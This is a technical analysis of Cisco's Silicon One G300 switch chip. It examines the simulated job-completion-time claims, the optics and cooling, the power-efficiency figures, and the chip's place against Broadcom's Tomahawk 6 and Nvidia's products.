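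Cisco gives numbers for the G300's results but shows the random spraying results only as bars in charts. The first four values in the last column follow from the time savings and job completion times Cisco reports. For scenarios 5 and 6, the charts' scale ends at 50 percent, so the bars can't be higher than that.

Cisco lists all-to-all exchanges among its test methods, but all six scenarios use ring all-reduce. The white paper therefore has no results for the pattern that is more likely to cause incast. The size of the cluster in scenario 6 is also unclear, because the heading gives 16,384 GPUs and the text below it gives 8,192. The 512 groups of 16 add up to 8,192 GPUs, so if the cluster had 16,384, half of it would have been idle.

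### From microseconds to minutes

To turn CCT into JCT, Cisco used measurements from a training job for Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta. Each training step consisted of 496.82 milliseconds of computing, 458.79 of communication and 61.86 of other overhead. Cisco's formula for one step amounts to

T = T_compute + α × T_comm − φ + T_overhead,

where α is the factor by which the network lengthens communication and φ is the communication time hidden behind computing. Cisco set φ to about zero, so the GPUs never compute and communicate at the same time. With a perfect network (α = 1), a step takes 1,017.47 milliseconds, and the job's 5,376 steps take 91.16 minutes.

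In scenario 4, random spraying takes about 1.91 times the ideal CCT, so a step lasts 1,435 milliseconds and the job takes 128.54 minutes. With the G300, α is about 1.03 and the job takes 92.49 minutes, 28 percent less.

| Traffic | Broken links | Random spraying | G300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all sprayed | none | about 92.8 min | 92.14 min | 0.7% |
| all sprayed | 2 | about 127.6 min | 92.18 min | 28% |
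| 12.5% pinned | none | 110.85 min | 92.90 min | 16% |
| 12.5% pinned | 2 | 128.54 min | 92.49 min | 28% |

Cisco doesn't give job completion times for random spraying in the first two rows, but they can be worked out from its other numbers. In scenario 1, the G300 saved 46 microseconds, which Cisco calls a 43 percent reduction. That makes sense only if random spraying took about 107 microseconds, or 4 percent, longer than the ideal. Over the whole job, the saving is about 37 seconds.

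Even a 0.7 percent saving would be worth about $1.2 million a year on a cluster of 8,192 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Cisco estimates that each GPU rents for roughly $22,000 a year, so the cluster would cost about $180 million a year. A 28 percent saving would be worth about $50 million.

Cisco doesn't say how many GPUs it measured for the model job, which kind they were or what network connected them. It also treats the measured communication time as the result of a perfect network, although the real network must have added some delay, which the formula then multiplies again.

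The simulated exchange lasts less than 3 milliseconds, while the job communicates for 459 milliseconds per step. Cisco applies the same α to both. For small random imbalances, this probably overstates the loss, because spraying evens out over longer transfers. The difference in duration matters much less for a broken link, which slows long and short transfers alike.

### Why two broken links nearly double the time

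The 8,192-GPU network has 4,096 links between leaves and spines. Losing two of them can almost double the CCT because random spraying keeps sending a full share of packets to a spine that has only half its normal capacity to one leaf, as in the example with spine 4. At full load those packets take twice as long, and the slowest group determines the CCT.

Cisco also tested random spraying with topology awareness, which reports broken links to the leaves. This brought the CCT within 3.98 percent of the ideal, and adding awareness of congestion on the leaf's own links brought it within 2.27 percent. The corresponding JCTs are about 92.8 and 92.1 minutes. Nearly all of the gain in scenario 2 therefore comes from topology awareness, and very little from choosing the least congested link for each packet.

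Cisco's formula also applies the slowdown from the broken links to all 5,376 steps, as if no one repaired them and the switches kept sending equal shares of traffic for more than two hours. If routing software instead took 30 seconds to reduce the affected spine's share, about 21 steps would run slowly and the job would lose roughly 9 seconds. Large clusters have many such faults, so the losses would add up, but they would account for the 28 percent difference only if each fault went uncorrected for a long time.

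Not every network would correct it. With plain equal-cost routing, the leaf still has a working path through the damaged spine and may keep treating it like the others. The operator needs weighted routing, which Cisco offered before the G300. Cisco's *Intelligent Packet Flow Solution Overview* lists it with weights based on live measurements.

Pinned traffic is a better argument for the G300, because the imbalance lasts as long as the traffic does. In scenario 3, pinned packets take up half the capacity of 32 of the 64 uplinks on the leaves that carry them. Random spraying spreads the other three quarters of the traffic evenly, adding a load equal to 75 percent of each uplink's capacity. The half-filled uplinks have only 50 percent left, so they need 1.5 times as long to send their share. This is close to the 48 percent slowdown calculated from the job completion times. The G300 avoids the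 slowdown by sending more packets over the emptier paths, and the job takes 16 percent less time.

Whether a buyer would see that gain depends on how much traffic has to stay on fixed paths. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (McClure, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that operators often give the largest AI jobs their own network, where traffic is uniform and starts at nearly the same time. Such a cluster is closer to the scenarios without pinned traffic, while one that several customers share, or that includes NICs that can't handle out-of-order packets, is closer to the scenarios with pinned traffic.

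Cisco describes scenarios 5 and 6 as realistic deployments, with 250-meter cables between leaves and spines, but the 28 percent claim comes from neither. If random spraying takes at most 50 percent longer than the ideal in these scenarios, Cisco's formula gives a JCT of no more than about 112 minutes, against roughly 93 for the G300, a reduction of at most 17 percent. Cisco doesn't explain why two broken links slow jobs less when the cables are longer.

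### When GPUs compute and communicate at once

Cisco says it chose a job with almost no overlap between computation and communication so that network improvements would show directly. Training software usually tries to avoid this. Cisco's job uses fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which the GPUs divide up the data needed for training instead of each storing all of it. *Starscream* (2026) describes how FSDP normally hides the resulting traffic by collecting the data for the next layer of the model while the GPU computes the current one. Some waiting remains, especially with large models or when each GPU processes only a few examples at a time. Araujo and colleagues likewise say that OpenAI and Microsoft aim to overlap computation and communication as much as possible, so that computation determines the length of a step.

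*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports measurements from training a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 of Huawei's Ascend processors. The standard PyTorch software hid 71 percent of the communication behind computation, and the processors spent 25 percent of each step waiting for data. An improved version hid 85 percent and cut the wait to 10 percent. In Cisco's job, the wait is 45 percent of each step. The Ascend test ran on a small system with a different kind of network, so its percentages don't apply directly to a cluster of 8,192 GPUs, but they show that a job with no overlap between communication and computation is an unfavorable choice.

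Rerunning Cisco's formula with the slowdowns from scenario 4 shows how much the assumption matters. If computing and communication fully overlap, a step takes as long as the longer of the two, plus the overhead.

| Job | Random spraying | G300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's job, no overlap | 128.5 min | 92.5 min | 28% |
| Cisco's job, full overlap | 84.0 min | 50.1 min | 40% |
| Half the communication, no overlap | 89.3 min | 71.3 min | 20% |
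| Half the communication, 71% hidden | 61.5 min | 56.3 min | 9% |
| Half the communication, full overlap | 50.1 min | 50.1 min | none |

Overlapping communication with computing can increase the G300's advantage or eliminate it, depending on how much a job communicates. Cisco's job spends 497 milliseconds computing. On the G300, its communication takes 474 milliseconds and can finish during that time, but random spraying stretches it to 876 milliseconds, so the job has to wait. With overlap, the G300's advantage therefore grows to 40 percent. If the job communicated half as much, even the slower network would finish before the computing did, and the G300 would save no time.

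These results still depend on two links being broken and nobody working around them. If every link worked and all traffic were sprayed, Cisco's own job with full overlap would gain nothing from the G300, because both methods would finish communicating in under 480 milliseconds.

Full overlap is also an ideal. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) found that computing slows down when a GPU communicates at the same time, because the two compete for the same hardware. A real job will usually fall between the rows of the table, and an operator can work out where by recording how long the GPUs wait for data in each step.

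### Whether random spraying represents the competition

Cisco has described the baseline for its comparison in several ways. It called the baseline "simulated non-optimized path selection" in the press release but wrote of "advanced packet spray implementations" in the launch post. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, called it "non-optimized infrastructure" in a blog post that Raynovich (2026) quotes in *Cisco Boosts AI Networking Portfolio*. Patel also called the impact "measurable", though the numbers came from simulations. Cisco's *Networking for the Agentic Era*, another post from launch day, gives no baseline.

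The white paper measures the 28 percent against random spraying, which improves on ECMP but is the simplest way to spray. Cisco's results also include spraying with local congestion awareness. In Cisco's chart, that method has a job completion time of 110 minutes when all traffic is sprayed and two links are broken. Compared with that, the G300's full set of features would save 16 percent instead of 28.

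McClure and colleagues, two of whom work at Nvidia, compared seven methods in a simulated network of 128 machines with 800 Gbps links. They modeled Nvidia's Spectrum-X as a switch that sorts its outgoing queues into a few classes by length and picks at random among the shortest. When every link worked, this method, random spraying and two others that choose a path for each packet performed almost equally. Their times for all-to-all exchanges were within 1 percent of the shortest possible. Like Cisco's scenario 1, these results show that a better switch can gain very little on a healthy network with uniform traffic.

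The methods performed differently once 1 percent of the links failed at random. While the routing tables were out of date, the Spectrum-X model did poorly because the queue for a broken link can be short, so the model may choose that link. NICs that detected missing packets and avoided the path did better. After the switches had updated their routes and weights, the NIC-based and switch-based methods again performed about the same.

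This supports part of Cisco's argument. The switch-based method kept up in an all-to-all exchange only if updates arrived within about ten round trips, or about 60 microseconds in this network. McClure and colleagues cite actual update times from hundreds of microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, and they recommend that switch makers shorten them. If the G300 reacts within microseconds, as Cisco says, it would be fast enough. But the test covers a single exchange lasting little more than a millisecond. In a job with thousands of steps, slow routing updates harm only the exchanges around the time of the fault.

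Competitors' equipment can already handle these faults in production when the NICs choose the paths. Araujo and colleagues report that failures between leaves and spines "can largely be ignored" in their MRC clusters, where operators still repair the links, but at low priority. A comparison with a network that never avoids a broken link means little to the owners of such clusters. The comparison is more relevant to a company whose switches spray packets randomly without weighted routing and whose NICs can't choose paths.

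Cisco also says in *Networking for the Agentic Era* that the gains increase with larger models, bigger clusters and more network layers. The white paper doesn't test this. Both of its networks have two layers, and it calculates JCT only for 8,192 GPUs. McClure and colleagues did find that the differences between methods increase with network size but shrink as messages get longer.

### Figures that don't fit together

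Cisco makes larger claims against ECMP, which it calls standard Ethernet. On a healthy network, it calculates a job completion time of 255.37 minutes with ECMP and 92.14 minutes with the G300, a reduction of 64 percent. The ECMP figure requires a collective completion time five times the ideal, which can happen when ten 400 Gbps flows land on the same 800 Gbps link. Cisco also simulated ECMP with each transfer split into 128 flows, which should spread the load better, so the fivefold slowdown probably comes from the simulation with one flow per transfer.

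Cisco extrapolated the result for ECMP with broken links rather than simulating it. It took the factor by which two broken links slowed random spraying and applied it to ECMP. The white paper's text gives the result as 499.67 minutes and its chart gives 423, so the document claims a reduction of 82 percent in one place and 78 percent in another. Repeating the extrapolation with the other published numbers gives 423 minutes, so 78 percent is the figure that follows from Cisco's method.

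Multiplying the two slowdowns is doubtful because it assumes that the break delays the group that is already slowest. Under ECMP, that group is waiting for the most crowded link in the network. Only two of the 4,096 links fail, and a break elsewhere would delay other groups, which may still finish earlier. The 64 percent figure is safer because Cisco did simulate it, but it compares the G300 with the weakest way to run an AI network.

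Two of the CCT percentages are also misleading. Cisco describes the result of scenario 1 as a "43% lower CCT", but the 46 microseconds saved are only 1.6 percent of random spraying's whole CCT. They are 43 percent of its excess over the ideal. Cisco also reports savings of up to 2,389 microseconds and a CCT reduction of up to 87 percent. The saving best fits scenario 2, where it is about 46 percent of random spraying's CCT. The 87 percent could be a share of the excess in another scenario, but it can't be a share of the whole CCT in any comparison with random spraying.

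In a later post about its Intelligent Packet Flow features, Cisco used the same 87 percent figure for a comparison with ECMP instead. The post also says the G300 comes within "24%" of the ideal CCT. The white paper gives 2 to 4 percent, so "24%" is probably "2–4%" with the dash missing.

In the white paper, the G300 with pinned traffic takes longer to finish the job when all links work (92.90 minutes) than when two are broken (92.49 minutes), which looks wrong. The CCT for the healthy network implies about 92.3 minutes, so the 92.90 figure may be an error. Correcting it would change the gain by less than a percentage point.

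### Measurements on real hardware

No customer or independent laboratory appears to have published a performance test of the G300 by early December 2026. Cisco cautions that production results may vary with the model, how the GPUs divide the work and the size of the cluster. The available hardware tests come from Cisco and used earlier chips.

In one of them, Cisco compared its switches with Nvidia's two kinds of network, Spectrum-X and InfiniBand. Cisco's *Uncompromised Ethernet Performance and Benchmarking for AI ML Fabric* reports that all-reduce ran about as fast on Silicon One as on either of them. The figures for Nvidia came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Cisco acknowledged that it didn't know how the firm had run those tests. The result suggests roughly equal performance on a working network, as the simulations without faults would also predict.

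Cisco and AMD tested the G200 on 128 of AMD's MI300X GPUs, with AMD's Pollara NICs and either four or six switches. Cisco reports that when all connections were active, both the slowest and the fastest ran close to the link's full 400 Gbps, whether traffic stayed on one leaf or crossed a spine. These even speeds are good evidence that the network balanced its load, but the test doesn't show whether the balancing came from the switches or the NICs.

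The companies also tested incast, with 31 GPUs sending to each receiver and 3,968 connections active at once. Cisco again reports bandwidths close to 400 Gbps. This must be the total for each GPU, because 31 senders sharing a 400 Gbps link get an average of about 13 Gbps each.

Cisco and AMD trained Llama 3.1-8B, the model Cisco used for its job completion time (JCT) formula, on eight servers with 64 GPUs. They followed the fixed rules of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, but the published results don't include a run with a broken link or with another maker's switches.

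## The switches, optics and cooling built around the chip

The G300 needs a circuit board, a power supply, cooling and an operating system to forward packets, and most of its links need optical modules. Cisco supplies all of these with two switches, the N9364-SG3 (also written N9364F-SG3) in its N9000 line and the 8132 in its 8000 line. Cisco's figures imply that the optics can draw more power than the rest of the switch, including the chip.

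### Two switches and several operating systems

Brinkmann and Söldner report that the new systems have 64 OSFP (octal small form-factor pluggable) slots for 1.6 Tbps modules. Each module has eight lanes, so 64 modules use all 512 lanes of the chip. Cisco says the modules also work for server links of 800, 400 or 200 Gbps. The 750-switch network for 128,000 GPUs depends on splitting each module into eight links, because each switch needs 512 ports from 64 slots. A module on a leaf switch then carries the links of eight GPUs, so removing it disconnects all eight.

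Since both lines use the same chip, a buyer chooses between them largely based on software. The operating system runs on a small, ordinary processor next to the G300, where it exchanges routes with other switches and fills the G300's tables.

NX-OS is Cisco's own system for data center switches. ACI (Application Centric Infrastructure) adds a central controller. Engineers specify which groups of applications may communicate, and the controller generates the settings for every switch. SONiC (Software for Open Networking in the Cloud) is open-source and runs on chips from several makers. Hyperscalers use it widely, as Cisco notes in its data sheet for the 8100 branch, because it lets them manage switches from different suppliers in the same way.

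At first the two lines served different customers, with the N9000 running NX-OS and ACI and the 8000 running SONiC. *OCP 2026* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that Cisco extended SONiC to its Nexus 9000 hardware in October, including models that use Nvidia's switch chips. Customers can install the community version, adapt it with Cisco's development kit, or use a version that Cisco tests and supports. NX-OS still has one advantage over SONiC, a feature called Live Protect that can shield a switch from a newly disclosed security flaw until the operator has time to install the full patch. Cisco doesn't expect to offer Live Protect for SONiC before mid-2027.

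Nexus One is the software for managing the switches. Raynovich dates its launch to November 2025, when Cisco used it to bring ACI and NX-OS together. The February update lets operators set up and monitor networks at several sites from one place. It also matches network measurements with AI jobs, so an engineer can check whether a slow job has GPUs behind a congested port. Customers can analyze the measurements in Splunk, Cisco's data analysis software, without moving them elsewhere, which matters to governments and regulated companies. AI Canvas, a conversational assistant, helps engineers trace faults but leaves the decisions to them. Enterprises and neoclouds stand to gain most from these tools, since hyperscalers usually write their own.

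### How a module turns voltage into light

The G300 sends data as a voltage with four levels. The signal crosses the circuit board and a connector to reach the optical module, and arrives weakened and smeared. In a conventional module, a digital signal processor (DSP) measures the voltage, determines which level the chip sent, and produces a clean copy with accurate timing. A driver circuit amplifies the copy and applies it to a modulator, which varies a steady laser beam among four brightness levels. At the other end of the fiber, a photodiode converts the light into a current, an amplifier converts the current into a voltage, and a second DSP restores the signal for the receiving chip.

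Retimed optical modules contain a DSP that restores the signal's timing. The DSP uses a large part of the module's power and repeats work that the SerDes on the switch chip can also do. Linear pluggable optics (LPO) omit the DSP. Their driver and amplifiers pass the signal on without retiming it, so the SerDes at each end has to correct the distortion from the board, connector and optics together. This works only if the SerDes is good enough and the optics distort the signal predictably. Removing the DSP also makes faults harder to locate, because no circuit in the module checks the signal.

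Cisco says its 800 Gbps LPO modules use 50 percent less power than retimed ones and can cut the power of the whole switch by 30 percent. The two numbers together show how much of the power goes into optics. If optics take a share s of the total, halving their power saves s/2, so

s/2 = 0.30, and s = 0.60.

If a switch with retimed modules drew 100 units of power, the optics would use 60 and everything else 40. LPO would halve the optics' share to 30, bringing the total to 70. The saving is smaller for a leaf switch that connects to its GPUs over copper. If only half its slots hold optical modules, LPO cuts its power from 70 units to 55, or 21 percent.

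Operators may have to choose between the 30 percent saving from linear optics and the G300's full bandwidth. A presentation by Cisco (2025) marks the industry agreement on linear optics as complete for 100 Gbps lanes, so the LPO modules probably have eight of those lanes and would leave half of the chip's capacity unused. Lanes at 200 Gbps leave the SerDes much less margin for correcting errors, and Cisco did not describe its 1.6 Tbps modules as linear when it announced them.

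### Moving the optics next to the chip

Co-packaged optics shorten the electrical path by putting the parts that convert between electricity and light on the same package as the switch chip. Fibers run from there to the front of the switch. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, a 200 Gbps signal loses up to 22 decibels on its way to a pluggable module but only about 4 on its way to a co-packaged one. A 22-decibel loss leaves less than 1 percent of the signal's power, while a 4-decibel loss leaves about 40 percent, so circuits in a co-packaged design need to do far less to repair the signal.

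Nvidia puts the power at 30 watts per interface for pluggable modules and 9 for co-packaged optics. Applied to the switch above, those numbers give:

| Optics | Power for optics | Power for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retimed modules | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Linear modules | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Co-packaged | 18 | 40 | 58 |

Linear modules would therefore deliver most of the saving. The comparison favors co-packaged optics, because NVIDIA, which sells them, says pluggable modules "often" draw 30 watts and its own design goes "as low as" 9.

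Cisco's Martin Lund gave Techzine a similar estimate in February, a reduction of up to 70 percent. He called silicon photonics, which builds optical parts with chipmaking methods, the next major transition, with co-packaging as its first phase. But he noted that lasers wear out. A technician can replace a pluggable module in a minute, but a failed laser inside the package could mean removing the whole switch. One answer is to keep the lasers in separate plug-in units and send their light to the package through fibers.

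Nvidia instead expects reliability to improve tenfold, because a co-packaged switch has fewer components that can fail. Both views could be right, since failures may be rarer but take longer to repair. An operator would need to know both the failure rate and the repair time to tell which design loses more GPU time.

Cisco built the G300 switches for pluggable modules. As of October 2026, it had not chosen one design for the future. TechSpot's *Nvidia and Cisco unveil next-gen network interface* (2026) reports that Cisco expects pluggable modules to exist alongside co-packaged optics and near-packaged optics (which sit on the circuit board beside the chip's package). Cisco has a commercial reason to keep pluggable modules going. It bought the optics maker Acacia in 2021, and Raynovich describes Cisco as unusual among network suppliers in owning a large optical components business.

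### USFP, a module for the next generation

On 12 October 2026, Cisco and Nvidia announced a new module format, the Ultra-Dense Small Form Factor Pluggable (USFP). The announcement is the clearest sign that both companies expect pluggable optics to last, even though Nvidia also sells co-packaged optics. Cisco (2026) says USFP will be the first module for 400 Gbps electrical lanes, with four times the bandwidth density and 1.3 times the power efficiency of optics with 200 Gbps lanes.

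The factor of four comes from doubling both the number of lanes and the speed of each lane. *重塑AI工厂互联格局*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the first planned module fits 16 lanes into the size of an OSFP module, which has eight. At 400 Gbps each, the 16 lanes carry 6.4 Tbps instead of 1.6. A later version with 32 lanes would reach 12.8 Tbps.

More lanes require more contacts, which USFP arranges in a two-dimensional grid. The high-speed contacts close only after the technician has pushed the module into place, which reduces wear and gives cleaner signals. 李 says the connector should also improve signals at 200 Gbps per lane. A G300 switch could in principle use the connector at that rate, with 32 slots instead of 64, but the chip's lanes are too slow for the format's full speed.

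Heat will be a harder problem. A module with four times the bandwidth and 1.3 times the efficiency draws about 3.1 times the power. If Nvidia's 30-watt figure describes a 1.6 Tbps module, a 6.4 Tbps module would draw about 92 watts, just below the 100 watts that, according to TechSpot, USFP allows without a cooling circuit inside the module. At the same efficiency, the 12.8 Tbps version would draw about 185 watts, so it would need much more efficient optics or another way to remove heat. A switch with 64 of the smaller modules would carry 409.6 Tbps and use almost 6 kilowatts for optics alone.

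Narcisi reports that Cisco and Nvidia plan to turn USFP into an open specification through an industry project. Two large connector makers, TE Connectivity and Amphenol, are already working on parts. If many companies make the same module, buyers can compare prices and switch suppliers. By mid-October, Cisco and Nvidia had given no date for a product, and 李 describes the format as still in the design stage.

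### Air or liquid

Customers can order the G300 systems with air cooling or full liquid cooling. Water can carry about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. To remove 3 kilowatts with a temperature rise of 15 degrees Celsius, a switch must move about 165 liters of air per second but only 0.05 liters of water. The air-cooled version needs fans and space for heat sinks. In the liquid-cooled version, water flows through metal plates pressed against the hot parts. "100 percent" liquid cooling means no fans are needed to cool the other parts.

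Cisco offers both air-cooled and liquid-cooled G300 systems, and Narcisi describes both in an account of the first deliveries. Techzine's February report that the chip produces so much heat that it requires liquid cooling therefore can't be strictly true. Liquid cooling makes most sense in a building that already has it for the GPUs. An operator without pipes at the racks would have to pay to install them before saving anything on fans.

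### Where the "nearly 70 percent" comes from

Cisco says in its press release that the fully liquid-cooled systems improve energy efficiency by nearly 70 percent, and in the same sentence that one new system offers the bandwidth that previously took six. This suggests that the efficiency figure compares one new system with six older ones, but the release gives no wattage for either.

The older machine is most likely the N9364E-SG2. Cisco's data sheet gives it 64 ports of 800 Gbps and 51.2 Tbps in a case two rack units high (about 9 centimeters). If each old switch draws one unit of power, the six draw 6. A saving of 70 percent leaves

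6 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.8 units

for the new switch. It therefore draws 1.8 times as much as one old switch and carries twice as much data, so it uses only 10 percent less energy per bit. If "nearly 70" means 68 percent, the new switch draws 1.92 units and the improvement per bit is just 4 percent.

Almost all of the saving comes from using fewer switches. Even if the G300 switch were no more efficient than its predecessor and drew twice as much power, replacing six of the older switches with one would save 67 percent. Two-thirds of the six switches' ports only connect them to each other, and the larger switch eliminates those links and their optics. Liquid cooling, the newer manufacturing process and the new optics would account for the remaining 3 percentage points.

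The result for a buyer then depends on how many switches the G300 removes:

| Change | Old switches | G300 switches | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large switch in place of six | 6 | 1 | 70% |
| 128,000 GPUs at 200 Gbps, three layers reduced to two | 2,500 | 750 | 46% |
| 30,000 GPUs at 200 Gbps, two layers before and after | 352 | 176 | 10% |

The figure would also be near 10 percent for a cluster with several planes, because the G300 halves the number of switches there without removing a layer.

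The 70 percent efficiency improvement could also mean 70 percent more data for the same energy. If Cisco meant that, and compared one new switch with one old one, the G300 switch would draw about 1.2 times as much power as its predecessor for twice the bandwidth, which would be a large improvement in the hardware itself. The mention of six systems makes this reading less likely. Power measurements of both switches, with the same kind of optics in every slot, would show which reading is correct. Cisco could also show what liquid cooling contributes by publishing the power draw of both its air-cooled and liquid-cooled G300 switches.

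The press release's summary attributes the saving to liquid cooling "along with new optics". Cisco probably means the 1.6 Tbps modules, each of which replaces two older ones. It is unlikely to mean the 800 Gbps LPO modules, since 64 of them can't supply the bandwidth of six old switches.

### The P200 and the 8223 for links between data centers

For networks between sites, Cisco sells the P200, a routing chip with half the G300's capacity and far more memory. Cisco's data sheet for the Nexus 9364E-SP2R, an N9000 switch with this chip, lists 144 megabytes of buffer on the chip and 16 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips mounted close to the processor. The sheet gives the switch's bandwidth as 102.4 Tbps, counting traffic in both directions. Its 64 ports of 800 Gbps add up to 51.2 Tbps in each direction, so it is slower than a switch with a G300.

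At full load, 16 gigabytes hold 2.5 milliseconds of traffic, about 125 times as long as the G300's buffer lasts. The benefit shows on long links, where a switch may have to store everything a port receives during one round trip after it has asked the sender to stop:

| Length of the link | Data from one 800 Gbps port | Ports a G300 can cover | Ports a P200 can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 100 MB | 2 | 64 |
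| 250 km | 250 MB | 1 | 64 |
| 1,000 km | 1 GB | none | 16 |

This worst case assumes that every port fills up at once, but it explains why Cisco needs a second chip for long distances and why even the P200 can't guarantee lossless traffic on all its ports across a continent. Cisco's data sheet mentions distances of hundreds or thousands of kilometers. At the upper end, operators have to slow senders early or accept that some packets will be resent.

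The 8223 is a router with the same chip and also has 64 ports of 800 Gbps. Cisco sells it in four versions, which differ in their module slots (QSFP-DD or OSFP) and software (Cisco's router system IOS XR or an open alternative). All four support MACsec, which encrypts the traffic on each link. Encryption matters more between sites than inside a building because the fiber often runs through ground or ducts that the operator doesn't control.

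Long links also need different optics. Ordinary modules vary only the brightness of the light, and the signal fades or smears within a few kilometers. Coherent modules also vary the timing of the light waves and send separate data on two polarizations. The receiver compares the incoming light with its own laser, so it can recover much weaker signals. Cisco's 2025 presentation gives a reach of 120 kilometers for 800 Gbps coherent links. Cisco offers such modules for its P200 machines. In February it added 28.8 Tbps line cards, each enough for 36 ports of 800 Gbps, for customers who prefer a large chassis that they can fill gradually.

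Demand for these links is growing, though not always fast enough to require a 51.2 Tbps router. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a December IDC report in which nearly 90 percent of enterprises planned to increase the bandwidth between their data centers by more than 10 percent within a year. Over a third expected growth of 50 percent or more. A company that needs 10 percent more bandwidth can usually add a few links to its existing routers.

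### The G302 for the top of the rack

A G300 has more capacity than some parts of the network need. A top-of-rack switch connects the servers in one rack to the rest of the network, and a rack rarely holds more than a few dozen servers. In October 2026 Cisco introduced the G302 for these switches, mainly in front-end networks, which link servers to storage and users. If half of its 51.2 Tbps is used for servers, the G302 can connect 32 of them at 800 Gbps each. A G300 could connect 64, but many of its ports would go unused.

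The G302 can run 32 ports of 1.6 Tbps with the same modules as the G300, and Wheatley reports that it also supports liquid cooling directly on the chip. An operator can then use one type of module and one cooling system from the rack to the spine. Cisco, quoted by Narcisi, calls the G302 the first 1.6 Tbps top-of-rack chip for front-end networks, a narrow category because larger chips, including Cisco's own G300, already had 1.6 Tbps ports.

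At the same event, Cisco announced an even smaller switch, the 8001, which uses a chip called the A100L. It has ports of 1 or 10 Gbps for the management network, which engineers use to configure and monitor the equipment in a rack. The switch carries no AI traffic, but it runs SONiC, so customers who use SONiC on the large switches can manage the small ones with the same tools.

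## How Broadcom's and Nvidia's products differ

Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Nvidia's Spectrum-6 have the same 102.4 Tbps capacity as the G300, and the packet buffers of all three are within about 6 percent of each other in size. The chips differ more in when customers could get them, which optics they support, and whether a buyer gets a bare chip, a finished switch or a network designed around Nvidia's GPUs.

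### Tomahawk 6, a chip for other companies' switches

Broadcom (2025) announced Tomahawk 6 on 3 June 2025, eight months before the G300 launch, and said the chip was already shipping. These were samples, which switch builders use to test their designs, according to Gazettabyte's *Part 2*, an interview with Broadcom's Peter Del Vecchio. On 12 March 2026, a month after the G300 launch, Broadcom (2026) said it was shipping Tomahawk 6 in production volume, less than three quarters after the first samples.

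Broadcom makes one version of the Tomahawk 6 with 512 lanes of 200 Gbps and another with 1,024 lanes of 100 Gbps. Mouser's *Broadcom BCM78910 102.4Tb/s Tomahawk® 6 Ethernet Switches*, a distributor's listing, shows that the two use different SerDes circuits. The slower lanes suit operators who already own processors or optical modules that run at 100 Gbps per lane. This equipment would leave half of a G300's capacity unused, but the 1,024-lane Tomahawk 6 can connect to 128 eight-lane modules of 800 Gbps at its full 102.4 Tbps. Signals on the 100 Gbps lanes also travel farther through copper.

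The chips may also differ in construction. Broadcom's *102.4-Tb/s Multilayer CPO Switch with 200G SerDes*, a product brief for the version with co-packaged optics, describes a "multi-die design" (several pieces of silicon in one package). Broadcom says this spreads the heat and makes air cooling possible. Cisco and Marvell each appear to use a single die.

The brief lists a 267-megabyte buffer in a single pool, with 12 queues per port. An operator can use the extra queues to give different kinds of traffic different shares of a port, though priority flow control (PFC) can pause only eight classes separately. Cisco doesn't publish the number of queues on the G300.

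Broadcom calls its path selection Cognitive Routing 2.0. The switch can balance load over its own links, and global load balancing also accounts for conditions elsewhere in the network. The brief also lists fast failover when a link breaks, early congestion notices to senders and packet trimming. Cisco's "fabric-level congestion awareness" therefore has a direct counterpart, and the G300's advantage over random spraying is little evidence of how it would perform against Tomahawk 6. Broadcom doesn't say how quickly its chip reacts to a distant fault.

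The chips differ more clearly in programmability. Builders can adjust many of Tomahawk 6's tables, counters and hashing rules, but Broadcom's brief mentions no language for writing new packet programs, as builders can do in P4 on the G300. Broadcom instead emphasizes that software for its earlier chips carries over. A company with years of code for Broadcom switches may value that more than being able to define new packet headers.

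Broadcom promotes the chip as open and says it works with any NIC. That is true of ordinary Ethernet traffic, and the chip also complies with the Ultra Ethernet specifications. But the product brief labels one form of packet trimming "Broadcom-proprietary", so an operator who relies on it would need to check whether other makers' switches and NICs support it.

### Who builds the switches

Broadcom's launch announcement included endorsements from Arista, Juniper, Nokia and Supermicro, which sell under their own names, and from manufacturers such as Accton and Celestica, which also build switches for cloud companies. These firms use the same chip and compete with each other on hardware, software and price.

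HPE Juniper had begun shipping its QFX5250 by mid-June 2026, according to Sharma. It has 64 ports of 1.6 Tbps, and metal cooling plates cover the switch chip, the control processor, the power converter and all 64 optical modules. Arista announced its own Tomahawk 6 switches that month, which can run Arista's operating system or open ones. The first deliveries are due in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Converge Digest.

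Broadcom's lead over Cisco therefore depends on the customer. A hyperscaler that designs its own switches could start testing Tomahawk 6 in mid-2025 and buy it in volume by March 2026. A company that wanted a finished Arista switch had to wait until about when Cisco aimed to release its own G300 systems.

### Optics in the package, and a second job inside the rack

Broadcom introduced Tomahawk 6 – Davisson, a version with co-packaged optics, in October 2025 (Broadcom, 2025). Sixteen optical engines of 6.4 Tbps each sit next to the switch chip, and 512 pairs of fibers connect them to the front panel. Each pair carries 200 Gbps, so a 1.6 Tbps port uses eight pairs. The lasers are in separate units that a technician can replace, which avoids the worst repair problem with co-packaging.

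With Davisson, Broadcom again announced that a product was shipping, while saying in the same release that early customers were receiving samples. Broadcom claims a 70 percent cut in the optics' power use, the same figure Cisco's Martin Lund gave for co-packaging in general. It also promises fewer brief link failures, but the supporting study tested the previous generation, which had half the bandwidth. Davisson can exchange data with linear pluggable modules at 200 Gbps per lane, probably twice the lane speed of Cisco's linear modules.

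Broadcom also sells Tomahawk 6 for scale-up networks. A single chip can connect 512 processors at 200 Gbps each, with only one switch between any two. Processors in a rack need much more bandwidth than that, so a builder would use several switches in parallel. With 16 chips, for example, each of the 512 processors could have one 200 Gbps link to every chip, giving each processor 3.2 Tbps in total. Broadcom has published a free specification, Scale-Up Ethernet, for companies that want to put a matching interface in their AI processors.

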